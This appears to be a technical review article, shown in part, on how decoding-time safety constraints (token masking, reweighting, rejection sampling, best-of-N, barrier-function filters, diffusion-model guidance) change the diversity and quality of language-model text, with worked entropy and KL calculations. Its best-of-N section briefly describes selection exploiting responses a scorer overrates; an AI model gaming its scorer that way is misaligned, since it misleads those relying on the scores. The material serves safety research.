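# How safety constraints at decoding time affect the diversity and quality of generated text

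## How safety constraints enter text generation

Given some text, a large language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and decoding turns those probabilities into a finished response. Developers usually try to make a model safe by training it, for example with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of responses guide changes to the model's internal parameters. A safety constraint at decoding time acts on the output as the model produces it, without changing the parameters. This avoids the expense of retraining, and an operator can switch off or replace the constraint while the service keeps running. But changing which words a model produces can also change the diversity and quality of its text, including where the original text would have been harmless.

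### From probabilities to text

Models work in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. "It is a nice day." comes to six. At each step the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one:

P(t) = exp(z_t / T) / Σ_s exp(z_s / T)

Here z_t is the logit of token t, the sum runs over all tokens s in the vocabulary, and T is a setting called the temperature. The decoder picks a token and appends it to the text, and the model then computes probabilities for the next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given everything before it.

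Suppose the text so far is "My new neighbour is" and only four words can follow. The table shows how often each word comes next under some common decoding rules. Figures are rounded.

| Decoding rule | kind | quiet | loud | vermin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, T = 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sampling, T = 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Sampling, T = 2 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
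| Top-p sampling, p = 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0 |

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it gives the same response every time. In their survey of decoding methods in *Beyond Tokens*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) note that it also tends to produce repetitive and predictable text, whereas human writing contains more unexpected words. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. A low temperature shifts the distribution towards the most likely tokens, and a high one flattens it. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, rescales their probabilities, and draws from that set. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens.

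Two of these rules never produce "vermin", and a higher temperature makes it more likely, even though none of the rules is a safety measure. How much a safety method changes the output therefore depends partly on the decoder it is used with.

### Where a safety method can act

The most direct intervention is to forbid the insult by token masking, which sets the probability of each forbidden token to zero and rescales the rest. In this example, that gives the same distribution as top-p sampling. The simplest way to decide what to forbid is a list of banned words, but harm seldom depends on a single word, so many methods use a classifier, a separate model that scores text for some property. *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2025) uses one in a filter that aims to keep Llama 3's text positive in tone. The filter appends each candidate token to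 the text so far, runs a sentiment classifier on the result, and discards the token if the score falls too far. It starts with the most probable candidate and works down until 30 have passed, then samples among them.

Miyaoka and Inoue prove that setting the probabilities of disallowed tokens to zero and rescaling the rest is the smallest change to the next-token distribution that satisfies the rule at that step, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (how far one distribution is from another). The result covers only one step because the filter ignores what may follow an allowed token. The filter can also remove sentences that begin badly but end well, such as their example "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!" An extended version therefore scores blocks of several tokens.

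Reweighting makes unwanted tokens less likely without removing them. If a method divides the weight of "vermin" by ten, its probability drops from 0.10 to about 0.01 and the other words gain a little. The new weights can come from a classifier that estimates whether the finished text will be acceptable, or from a second language model. Wang and colleagues describe the use of a second model as contrastive decoding and give it the form

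softmax(z⁺ + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

where z⁺ holds the logits of a model that writes in the desired way, z⁻ those of a model that does not, and α sets the strength. DExperts, a method for reducing toxic language, uses an "expert" and an "anti-expert" in this spirit: a token gains probability when the expert rates it likely and the anti-expert does not. The difference between two models is never purely a difference in safety, so harmless words move as well.

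Some methods check responses after the model has generated them. Rejection sampling generates whole responses until one passes a checker. Its output follows the model's own distribution, restricted to the allowed responses and rescaled. This is called exact conditioning, and the field's mathematics treats it as the ideal. Rejection sampling becomes slow when few responses pass. Best-of-N generates a fixed number of responses and returns the highest-scoring one, which may still be unsafe.

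Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *C-SafeGen*, roll text back instead of starting over. When their decoder detects the likely end of a sentence or line, it passes the text so far to a guardrail model, a classifier that sorts text into safe and harmful categories. If the safe category does not score far enough above the others, the decoder returns to the end of the previous claim and samples again. If it gets stuck, it randomly perturbs the model's cached internal state so that the next attempt differs. Kang and colleagues state a theorem that the procedure, without this last step, reproduces exact conditioning. This does not hold in general, because the decoder never goes back further than the latest claim and so keeps an acceptable opening however often it leads to unsafe text. The procedure matches exact conditioning only if every accepted opening has the same chance of a safe continuation.

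A method can also edit a language model's hidden states before the model computes any probabilities. A hidden state is the long list of numbers that a layer uses to represent a token, and the model computes the logits from the final one. Activation addition averages the hidden states of safe examples, subtracts the average for unsafe ones, and adds a multiple of the difference during generation, regardless of the text. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to separate safe from unsafe hidden states and corrects a state only when it violates the learned boundary. Both kinds of edit shift the probabilities of all tokens but set none to zero, so they place no hard constraint on the output. The word "vermin", for example, may become very rare but can still appear.

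Diffusion language models also allow safety constraints to be applied to a rough draft of the whole text before any of it is final. They start from a sequence of blanks or random tokens and fill in or revise many positions in parallel. *Primal-Dual Guided Decoding for Constrained Discrete Diffusion* (2026) states that constrained decoding methods that rely on left-to-right generation do not carry over to these models. *Constrained Discrete Diffusion* (Cardei, Christopher and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that, during denoising, searches for token probabilities that stay close to the model's own and whose most probable tokens form a text below a toxicity threshold. The search minimises the distance from the model's probabilities plus a penalty for toxicity, and it raises the penalty until the draft passes. *Primal-Dual Guided Decoding for Constrained Discrete Diffusion* estimates that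 this inner loop adds a computing overhead of 5 to 20 times.

### Hard constraints and what a guarantee assumes

A hard constraint gives forbidden outputs probability zero, for example by masking the word "vermin". A soft constraint only makes them rarer, such as by dividing the word's weight by ten. The difference matters most when the model offers few good options. Miyaoka and Inoue compared the block version of their filter with a method that picks the best-scoring of K candidate blocks. With K = 2, 30% of the texts from the best-of-K method were not positive. The filter produced no such texts, because it keeps generating until it has candidates that pass.

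A hard constraint guarantees only that the output passes the checker that defines "forbidden". A method can satisfy its classifier every time and still let through text that a person would call harmful, or block text that a person would find unobjectionable. The second error reduces variety without improving safety. Cardei and colleagues report zero toxicity violations according to a classifier that they trained on labelled online comments and used to define the constraint. Kang and colleagues derive an upper bound on the average risk of their system's output that holds with a chosen level of confidence. They define risk as one minus the probability that the guardrail model assigns to "safe", so the bound does not account for kinds of harm that the guardrail cannot detect.

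Barrier-function filters come from control engineering, where they keep vehicles from hitting obstacles. The designer chooses a function h that is zero or positive for acceptable states and negative for all others, then permits only those steps that keep h from falling too fast. Miyaoka and Inoue's rule for text is

h(x ⊕ t) ≥ γ h(x), with γ between 0 and 1,

where x is the text so far and x ⊕ t is the same text with token t added. If h(x) is not negative, the right-hand side is not negative either, so the longer text is acceptable too, and the argument repeats at every token. With γ = 0 any token passes that leaves the text acceptable. With γ = 1 the score may never fall.

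The proof is sound, but it requires an opening that is already acceptable and at least one passing token at every step. It also requires an h that separates good text from bad, and the filter is weaker here because its sentiment classifier was trained on whole texts but is applied to fragments such as "It is a". A rising score also does not ensure good writing. At γ = 1, one continuation of "I agree with you on" satisfied the constraint throughout but ended in a run of cheerful hashtags.

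Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada (2025), in *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, place the barrier inside the model. They treat text moving through the layers as continuous motion, and they prove that steering the representation of the first token is enough to keep the last one, which determines the next word, in a non-toxic region. The proof requires a toxicity score that is twice differentiable and always changes in some direction. They do not design the controller that would do the steering.

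*Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) adds a margin so that the text cannot stay at the toxicity threshold. Its theorems concern a classifier score and an idealised model without separate layers, rounding or random sampling, "not … the behaviour of a deployed LLM". The paper also shows that a margin can absorb the difference between the smooth score inside the filter and the real classifier's score. If the two differ by at most η, a margin of ε on the smooth score leaves a margin of at least ε − η on the classifier's score. No comparable bound connects the classifier's score to human judgement.

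Tran and colleagues also use barrier functions. Their guarantee holds only if the learned boundary captures the intended property, and it applies to hidden states, with no strict guarantee about the generated text. The boundary can differ from the actual safety of the text because they label every token of an unsafe training response "unsafe", even when its opening words are harmless.

The boldest-sounding guarantee belongs to Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*. They assume a function that assigns a safety cost to each token in its context, and a budget d for the whole response. A constraint on the average cost would permit a few terrible responses as long as the rest were clean. Ji and colleagues instead require every response to stay within budget, except for a set of responses with total probability zero, which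 is the usual meaning of "almost surely". To achieve this they track the remaining budget z, which starts at d. Leaving out a discount factor, each token with cost c reduces it:

z_{t+1} = z_t − c_t

Once the remaining budget z reaches zero, the penalty becomes infinite, so a decoding strategy with a finite expected penalty has zero probability of running out of budget. The argument holds only if costs are never negative, since otherwise later text could offset earlier harm. An optimal strategy with finite cost must also exist, which means that the model must have some way to answer the prompt within budget.

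The working system, InferenceGuard, replaces infinity with a large number and the optimal strategy with a search over blocks of text sampled from the model. It kept 91.04% of responses within budget for Alpaca-7B and 100% for Beaver-7B, a model that already had safety training. The cost model that defines the constraint also produced both figures. The theorem concerns an optimal strategy, which a finite search may fail to find, so the 91.04% result does not contradict it. The search also affects variety directly, because when it finds no safe block, it bars the tokens it has tried at each position, which tends to push the next attempts towards words that are less likely under the model.

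### Safer text and better text

Diversity is how much responses differ from one another, whether they answer one prompt or many. Repetition is how much a single response reuses its own words or phrases. A model can avoid repetition and still give everyone much the same answer. Fluency is how natural and grammatical a text reads, and coherence is how well its parts fit together and fit the prompt. Quality is the broadest of these terms and covers how well a response serves its purpose, so a fluent and coherent answer that is false or useless still has poor quality.

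Some papers report that constrained decoding produces text that is safer and also more varied or more coherent, even though a constraint removes options from the decoder. When Cardei and colleagues used a language model to grade their output, the detoxified text scored slightly higher for coherence than unconstrained text from the same base model. However, its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a scoring model predicts the text, was worse. It is therefore unclear whether such results reflect better text or only better scores.

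## Working out what an exact constraint does to diversity

Removing options from a distribution often makes the output less varied, but it can also make it more varied, and simple arithmetic shows when each happens. Exact conditioning is the clearest case to work through because it enforces the constraint and changes nothing else.

### Exact conditioning and entropy

Let P(y) be the probability that the model, with its usual decoding settings, gives the response y to some prompt. The unsafe mass ε is the total probability of all forbidden responses. Exact conditioning sets those to zero and gives every allowed response the probability

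P_safe(y) = P(y) / (1 − ε)

*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) states the same requirement for computer code as a rule about ratios. If the model gives one allowed output three times the probability of another, it must still do so under the constraint. Exact conditioning therefore cannot even out the allowed responses, and an allowed stock answer stays more likely than the others by the same factor as before.

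Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability:

H(P) = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

Entropy is measured in bits. A choice among N equally likely responses has an entropy of log₂ N bits, so each additional bit doubles the number of options. When the options aren't equally likely and the entropy is H bits, the effective number of options is 2 to the power H. The four words that could follow "My new neighbour is" have probabilities of 0.50, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10, which gives 1.74 bits, or about 3.3 effective options. Removing "vermin", the least likely word, reduces this to 1.42 bits, or about 2.7 options.

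### When removing text adds variety

One can split the choice of a response into two steps: whether it will be safe or unsafe, and then which response within that group. The entropy of the yes/no step is

h(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

and the step within the groups contributes their average entropy, weighted by how often each group occurs. The total is

H(P) = h(ε) + (1 − ε) H(safe) + ε H(unsafe)

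Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, and Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, prove this identity for models that solve problems with right and wrong answers. The proof needs only a checker that always gives the same response the same verdict, so it carries over to safety. Exact conditioning leaves a system with entropy H(safe), and the change in diversity is therefore

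H(safe) − H(P) = ε [H(safe) − H(unsafe)] − h(ε)

The term −h(ε) always reduces diversity, by at most one bit, because the system no longer varies between safe and unsafe text. The other term can raise or lower diversity. Overall diversity rises only if the forbidden responses were much more concentrated than the allowed ones.

| Distribution before the constraint | Entropy before | Entropy after |
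|---|---|---|
| One forbidden response at 0.5, fifty safe ones at 0.01 each | 3.82 bits | 5.64 bits |
| Fifty forbidden responses at 0.01 each, one safe one at 0.5 | 3.82 bits | 0 bits |

In the top row, the model gives the same response half the time, and the constraint removes that response. In the bottom row, the constraint removes everything except that response. Both rows start with the same entropy and the same unsafe mass, so knowing those two numbers isn't enough to tell whether diversity will rise or fall.

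Most models produce unsafe text much less than half the time, and a small ε makes it harder for the constraint to raise entropy. Entropy stays the same if the safe set has h(ε)/ε bits more entropy than the unsafe set, and rises only if the gap is larger. With ε = 0.05, the gap must exceed 0.286/0.05, or about 5.7 bits.

| Unsafe mass ε | Extra entropy the safe set needs | Same, as a ratio of effective options |
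|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.1 bits | 270 to 1 |
| 0.05 | 5.7 bits | 53 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 bits | 12 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 bits | 4 to 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 bits | 1.4 to 1 |

A ratio of 53 to 1 is large for single words but not for long responses, where small differences per token add up. Suppose unsafe responses are 100 tokens long with one bit of entropy per token, or 100 bits in total. Safe responses of the same length need only 1.06 bits per token to pass the break-even point. Length also matters, because a longer response has more places to vary. A constraint that removes curt replies can raise entropy without making the remaining text more inventive, and one that leaves mainly short refusals will usually lower entropy.

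If ε is small, diversity can rise only slightly. The identity implies that H(P) is at least (1 − ε) H(safe), so entropy can grow by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ε), which is a 5.3% rise for ε = 0.05. Decreases have no similar limit, because forbidden responses can be extremely varied even when their total probability is small.

Evidence from mathematics suggests that an exact constraint would reduce diversity, because failed attempts tend to be more varied than successful ones. Huang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on competition problems and found that its wrong answers usually had several times the entropy of its right ones. Yu and colleagues trained models of two sizes with six methods and measured uncertainty token by token. All twelve resulting models were more uncertain in failed attempts, and for ten of them the difference was statistically clear when comparing attempts at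 the same questions. But a maths problem has many wrong solutions and few right ones, and unsafe text need not follow that pattern. A request for a scam email may have countless harmful answers and one standard refusal, whereas an open-ended prompt may have a few stock slurs and countless harmless continuations. Predicting the effect therefore requires measuring the diversity of both safe and unsafe outputs on the prompts in question.

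The choice of entropy measure can also hide the effect. Many researchers record the average entropy of the next-token distributions along each response, which takes less computation to estimate than the entropy of whole responses. Yu and colleagues show that this average splits into a safe and an unsafe part with no h(ε) term. An evaluator who averages the original model's next-token entropies over accepted responses will therefore miss the loss from the yes/no step. In the neighbour example, removing "vermin" leaves that average at 1.74 bits, although the true entropy drops to 1.42.

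Entropy also does not distinguish new ideas from new wording. Yu and colleagues apply the same two-step argument to correct solutions, dividing their entropy into variety among strategies and variety in how each strategy is written out. The same division works for safe responses. A constraint could leave a model with fewer ideas but more ways of wording each one, and total entropy might still go up.

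### How far an exact constraint can move a score

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a new distribution Q from the original P is the average, over outputs of Q, of log₂(Q(y)/P(y)). Under exact conditioning this ratio is 1/(1 − ε) for every response that can occur, so the divergence is

KL(P_safe ‖ P) = −log₂(1 − ε)

as Huang and colleagues prove with right answers in place of safe ones. The cost is 0.074 bits for ε = 0.05 and one bit for ε = 0.5. No method that excludes all forbidden text can do better, because for any such method

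KL(Q ‖ P) = KL(Q ‖ P_safe) − log₂(1 − ε)

This minimality result applies to the whole response, whereas Miyaoka and Inoue's applied to a single token. The formula also separates the unavoidable effect of the constraint from the distortion that a particular method adds.

For anyone reading a results table, a bound on average scores is more useful. Take any score between 0 and 1 that applies to one response at a time, such as a coherence rating. Since the overall average is a weighted mix of the safe and unsafe averages,

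average(safe) − average(all) = ε [average(safe) − average(unsafe)]

The bracket lies between −1 and 1, so exact conditioning moves the average by at most ε. If the unconstrained model averages 0.70 and ε is 0.05, the constrained average must lie between 0.68 and 0.74. It reaches the top of that range only if every forbidden response scored zero. Harmful text is often fluent, so the actual shift in fluency should be much smaller.

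A larger reported shift has another cause. The method may have altered safe responses as well, or the decoding settings may have changed along with the constraint. Chance can also produce a large difference in a small sample. The value of ε may also be wrong. It must come from the checker that enforces the constraint, averaged over the same prompts as the score. A strict checker that blocks a lot of harmless text has an ε higher than the rate of harmful responses.

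The bound on how much a score's average can change is proportional to the score's range. Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1, so its average can change by up to 2ε. Perplexity has no upper limit, so removing a few bizarre responses can change its average by any amount.

An improvement within the bound can be real. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, study rules that block invalid answers to reasoning problems. Because invalid answers score nothing, removing them raises the probability of the correct answer if the rule permits it. Under exact conditioning, an accuracy of 0.60 would become 0.60/(1 − ε). Nguyen and colleagues enforce their rules by token masking, for which the formula differs, and report gains of up to 17.4% from rules of this kind. A rule that excludes the correct answer reduces accuracy to zero. They conclude that a constraint's effect depends on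 which outputs it removes.

Many diversity scores depend on several responses at once, and there the bound becomes weak. The chance that k independent responses are all allowed is (1 − ε)^k, and a set that passes looks just like k draws from P_safe. A 0-to-1 score computed over the whole set can therefore move by up to

1 − (1 − ε)^k

With ε = 0.05 and k = 25, this limit is about 0.72, which rules out very little. The limit is tighter for scores that average over pairs of responses. The expected value of such a score is the same as for a single pair, so the limit for k = 2 applies however many responses the evaluator samples. With ε = 0.05, that limit is just under 0.10.

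### Soft constraints as exponential tilting

A soft constraint needs a reward r(y), a number that is higher for more acceptable responses. Exponential tilting multiplies each probability by a factor that grows with the reward:

Q(y) = P(y) e^{r(y)/β} / Z

Z rescales the results to sum to one, and a smaller β makes the constraint stronger. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a short proof that this distribution is the unique best compromise between a high average reward and a small change to the model, where β is the weight on KL divergence. It is also the closest to the original of all distributions with the same average reward. Control theorists derived the formula in the 2000s, and according to Dymetman, researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

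Suppose the reward is 1 for safe responses and 0 for unsafe ones. Tilting then multiplies the weight of every safe response by the same factor, e^{1/β}, and the unsafe mass falls to

ε′ = ε / (ε + (1 − ε) e^{1/β})

A factor of ten reduces 0.05 to 0.005, with a KL divergence of 0.049 bits, compared with 0.074 bits for full removal. Huang and colleagues show that the proportions within each group do not change. As β approaches zero, the factor grows without limit and tilting approaches exact conditioning.

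The entropy identity still holds with ε′ in place of ε, and it implies that a soft constraint can increase diversity where a hard one would reduce it. Suppose one forbidden response has probability 0.5 and three safe ones share the other half equally, which gives an entropy of 1.79 bits. Tripling the weight of the safe responses makes all four equally likely and raises the entropy to 2 bits, while deleting the forbidden response from the original distribution lowers it to 1.58 bits. In general, entropy peaks when the unsafe responses' share of the probability equals their share of the effective options.

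If the reward has many levels, the first effect of a gentle tilt depends on whether it favours responses that were already likely. For a small change Δz to the logits, the change in entropy is approximately

ΔH ≈ −Cov(log P, Δz)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the likelier options tend to receive the larger increases. In training runs by Yu and colleagues, this approximation predicted the direction of the change in next-token entropy between successive checkpoints in 95.5% of cases, leaving out a run that failed. *No Free Lunch* (2025) derives the equivalent formula for whole responses. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) puts the rule in terms of correct answers: rewarding their likely tokens concentrates the distribution, and rewarding their rare tokens spreads it out. A safety reward that mostly confirms the model's usual choices will therefore make it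 more predictable.

Strong tilting by a graded reward magnifies differences that hardly matter. Suppose a classifier gives two harmless responses safety scores of 0.99 and 0.95. At β = 0.01, the tilt multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-scoring one by e⁴, or about 55. Exact conditioning would leave those odds unchanged. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that trained models often lose variety in a similar way, because with a weak KL penalty the distribution that training aims for is itself concentrated.

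Practical methods only approximate the tilted distribution over whole responses. One example is SASA, a detoxification method from *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (Ko, Chen and colleagues, 2024). For each candidate token, SASA measures how far the resulting text would lie from a boundary between toxic and non-toxic hidden states, and it raises the logits of tokens on the non-toxic side. Ko and colleagues prove that this rule is the optimal tilt at each step, but the reward at each step ignores how the text may continue. Methods that add vectors to hidden states can produce only some distributions. In *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that the ideal tilted distribution is generally not among them, and they search for the nearest one that steering can produce.

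### Rejection sampling and best-of-N

Rejection sampling, which redraws whole responses until one passes the checker, needs no formula for the exact distribution. Each attempt passes with probability 1 − ε, so the average number of draws is 1/(1 − ε), which is 1.05 for ε = 0.05 and 10 for ε = 0.9. The method therefore adds little computation for ordinary prompts but much more for the prompts on which a model's responses fail the checker most often.

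Sampling until a response satisfies the constraint can take too many draws to be practical. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B for test scripts for a database program. Only 2 of 500 responses obeyed the required grammar, which implies about 250 draws for each valid script. Token masking avoids these rejected draws but produces a different distribution from exact conditioning. Their method starts from a response generated with masking and repeatedly rewrites it from a random point onwards. It uses the model's own probabilities to accept or reject each rewrite, and with enough steps the distribution of results approaches exact conditioning.

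Other methods make rejection less wasteful. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) records every prefix that the checker has ruled out and subtracts its probability from later draws. The output still follows the exact distribution, and in the paper's experiments it was more diverse than with token masking. Li and colleagues let the decoder back up to any earlier token when most of a branch turns out to be forbidden.

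Best-of-N, by contrast, always stops after N responses. If the checker gives only a yes or a no, and ties are broken at random, the result is unsafe only when all N responses are unsafe, which has probability ε^N. With N = 4, that is about 6 in a million for ε = 0.05 and 66% for ε = 0.9. The proportions among safe responses don't change, so in this special case best-of-N is a form of exponential tilting.

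Best-of-n works differently when the score is graded, because it picks the highest-scoring response however small its lead. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) illustrates the difference with three responses whose probabilities are 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and whose rewards are 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. The table shows some of the resulting distributions. Its third row uses the tilt with the same average reward as best-of-4.

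| Method | Probabilities | Average reward | KL from the model | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.75, 0.20, 0.05 | 0.09 | 0 bits | 0.99 bits |
| Best-of-4 | 0.32, 0.50, 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.61 bits | 1.48 bits |
| Exponential tilt | 0.55, 0.21, 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.31 bits | 1.44 bits |
| Best-of-50 | 0.00, 0.08, 0.92 | 0.77 | 3.78 bits | 0.39 bits |

Best-of-4 gets the same average reward as the tilt, but its distribution ends up twice as far from the model's, mainly because it makes the mediocre middle response more likely. Its entropy goes up because the responses with higher reward were rare under the model. By N = 50, one response has most of the probability and entropy is well below its starting point. Best-of-N can therefore increase or reduce diversity, depending on N.

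*Soft Best-of-n Sampling* proposes choosing among the n candidates at random, with weights e^{r/β}, instead of always taking the one with the highest reward. The KL divergence between its output and the tilted distribution shrinks in proportion to 1/n. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes Best-of-Poisson, which comes almost as close to the tilted distribution by randomising the number of candidates.

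Selecting the top-scoring candidate also favours responses that the scorer overrates, and with more candidates, there is more likely to be one with a mistakenly high score. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) analyses this problem, known as over-optimisation, and proposes a form of rejection sampling that limits how far the output can move towards such responses. Plain rejection sampling can let through unsafe text that the checker wrongly accepts, but it gives that text no advantage over other accepted responses.

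## Checking what token-by-token enforcement adds

Most software for constrained generation uses token masking instead of exact conditioning, because masking needs only a single pass. Masking distorts the relative probabilities of the allowed responses, which can reduce or increase variety, or make the writing worse. These effects come from masking rather than from the constraint.

### Why masking differs from exact conditioning

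Let c(x) be the probability that the model, left to continue the text x, ends with an allowed response. To sample exactly, a decoder must choose the next token t with probability proportional to

P(t | x) · c(x ⊕ t)

Masking replaces c with 1 if any allowed ending remains and with 0 otherwise. It therefore treats an opening with a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching an allowed ending the same as an opening that is certain to reach one. Computing c itself is impractical because that requires summing over every possible continuation.

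For a whole response y of n tokens, masking gives

P_mask(y) = P(y) / (m₁ m₂ … mₙ)

where m_i is the total probability of the allowed tokens at step i. Exact conditioning divides the probability of every allowed response by the same number, 1 − ε. Under masking the divisor varies, and it is smallest for responses that pass through points where the model mostly favoured forbidden tokens. Those responses get the largest boost.

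*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. A model writes five binary digits, and all 32 strings are equally likely. The constraint allows 00000 and any string that begins with 1, which makes 17 allowed strings. Masking permits either digit at the first step, so half of all outputs begin with 0, and every one of those is 00000.

| Method | Probability of 00000 | Probability of each string beginning with 1 | Entropy |
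|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 1/32 | 1/32 | 5 bits |
| Exact conditioning | 1/17 | 1/17 | 4.09 bits |
| Token masking | 1/2 | 1/32 | 3 bits |

Masking leaves an effective 8 options, compared with 17 under the other method, although both enforce the same rule. The masked distribution has a KL divergence of 2 bits from the original model. Any method that excludes the 15 forbidden strings has a divergence of at least 0.91 bits, and masking adds the other 1.09.

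### When the distortion looks like diversity

Masking can also raise entropy. Suppose a model starts half of its responses with opening A and half with opening B, and each opening has only one safe ending. The model produces that ending 1% of the time after A and 99% of the time after B, so the two safe responses have probabilities of 0.005 and 0.495. Exact conditioning keeps them at odds of 1 to 99, which gives an entropy of 0.08 bits. Masking allows both openings and then forces each to its safe ending, so each response has a probability of 0.5 and the entropy is 1 bit.

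The masked system would therefore score higher on diversity, with 2 effective options instead of 1.06. But half of its outputs are a response that the unconstrained model would give once in 200 attempts. Exact conditioning doubles the probability of that response, while masking multiplies it by 100. The average surprise of a response, −log₂ P(y), is 1.08 bits under exact conditioning and 4.33 bits under masking. If the improbable response is also clumsy, masking increases both variety and incoherence by producing it more often.

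Improbable text is sometimes bad, as in a case from Li and colleagues. They asked a code model to complete a call that computes the rank of a matrix in version 2.0 of PyTorch, a machine learning library. The model gave a probability of 57.44% to `matrix_rank`, which that version no longer has, 19.21% to the correct replacement, `linalg.matrix_rank`, and only 0.20% to `matrix_power`, which does something else. Masking let the model begin with "matrix", since some valid names start that way, and only then blocked "rank". This raised the probability of `matrix_power` to 57.70% and left the correct answer at about 20%.

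The boost that masking gives the remaining option hardly depends on how bad that option is. In *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024) consider a model that writes two letters, each A or B, and may not write AA. Masking gives AB a probability of one half, even if the model would choose B after A only once in 10,000 times.

### What masking does to longer texts

Melcer and colleagues tested the effect on prose by banning a vowel. They gave Mistral-7B-Instruct five tasks, such as describing elephants or writing a story, and paired each task with each of the five vowels, which made 25 prompts. For each prompt, they generated up to 200 tokens with each of four methods. Four AI researchers who did not know which method had produced which text each rated 25 texts for quality and for whether the text used suitable words instead of dropping letters or using lookalike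 characters.

Two of the methods backtrack when they reach a banned letter. Park and colleagues introduced one of them, ASAp, in 2024 for grammar-aligned decoding. It subtracts the probability of the failed text and starts again from the beginning. Approximately aligned decoding makes the same subtraction but keeps part of the text, usually returning to a recent point where the model had several plausible options.

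| Method | Quality (1–5) | Follows the intent of the rule (1–3) | Model calls per token of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 4.68 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Token masking | 3.56 | 2.32 | 1.0 |
| ASAp | 1.72 | 2.36 | 321 |
| Approximately aligned decoding | 4.52 | 2.84 | 4.2 |

The masked texts contained misspellings such as "computionl modeles", along with Cyrillic letters that resemble the banned one. The mask blocks a word only when its next piece contains the banned letter, and by then the start of the word is already written. ASAp scored badly for a different reason. The experiment stopped each text after 2,000 model calls, when ASAp had often written only a word or two. The sample is small and each text had one rating, but the gap between 3.56 and 4.52 shows that much of the damage came from masking rather than from the ban on a letter.

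This was a severe test because every unconstrained response broke the rule. Melcer and colleagues also measured the distortion directly, using a simulated model that writes three letters, each A, B or C with equal probability. When they banned only AAA, masked output had a KL divergence of 0.0075 from the exact distribution. When they banned every string beginning with A except AAC, the divergence was 0.38. Approximately aligned decoding reduced that to 0.15.

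Masking can also leave text unfinished. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that a decoder can keep opening brackets until it runs out of tokens, because every step is valid on its own. *Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax* (Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni, 2026) reports a similar problem with GPT-2 Large and rules such as "the second word must be 'cat'". When "cat" was an unlikely second word, the model could keep adding letters to the first. Only 20.5% of its texts satisfied the rules within 64 tokens.

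The largest reported loss of fluency comes from a diffusion model. Kim and colleagues applied DINGO, a constrained decoder for such models, to the 8-billion-parameter model LLaDA, with 110 patterns for natural-language text. Perplexity, measured with Llama 3.1 8B, rose from 23.9 without constraints to 222.8, and an LLM judge rated the constrained text's fluency at about 4 out of 100. These figures may overstate how much the patterns themselves reduce fluency. *Twist, Don't Tilt* (Thimmaiah, Marinov and colleagues, 2026) explains that DINGO looks for the single most probable allowed text at each step instead of sampling one. Because the model predicts each position independently, the most probable combination of words may not make sense as a sentence.

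Kim and colleagues' own method, Diffinity, did far less harm. It works with PLAID, a model that represents the unfinished text as continuous numbers. At each step, Diffinity calculates the probability that the current draft will turn into text that matches the pattern, then shifts the draft to raise that probability. Its output matched the natural-language patterns 92.9% of the time, and generation took two to three times as long as without constraints. Perplexity was 60.0, against 61.6 for PLAID alone, but judged fluency fell from 46.0 to 35.8. Strengthening the guidance from 1.0 to 2.5 lowered perplexity from 73.6 to 60.0, which is usually read as an improvement, but judged fluency also fell, from 39.4 to 35.8.

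### Repairs and their costs

All the repairs estimate the missing factor c or correct for its absence, and they differ mainly in when they do the extra work.

**Sequential reweighting.** Sequential Monte Carlo methods write k partial texts in parallel. After each token, they weight every text and resample the set, which tends to copy texts with high weights and drop those with low weights. If the tokens are sampled under the mask, the weight at each step is m_i, the share of probability that the mask left in place. In the example with two openings, texts that start with A get a weight of 0.01 at the second step and those that start with B get 0.99, so resampling restores the 1 to 99 odds of A to B. The result approaches the exact distribution as k grows, and the computation grows roughly in proportion to k.

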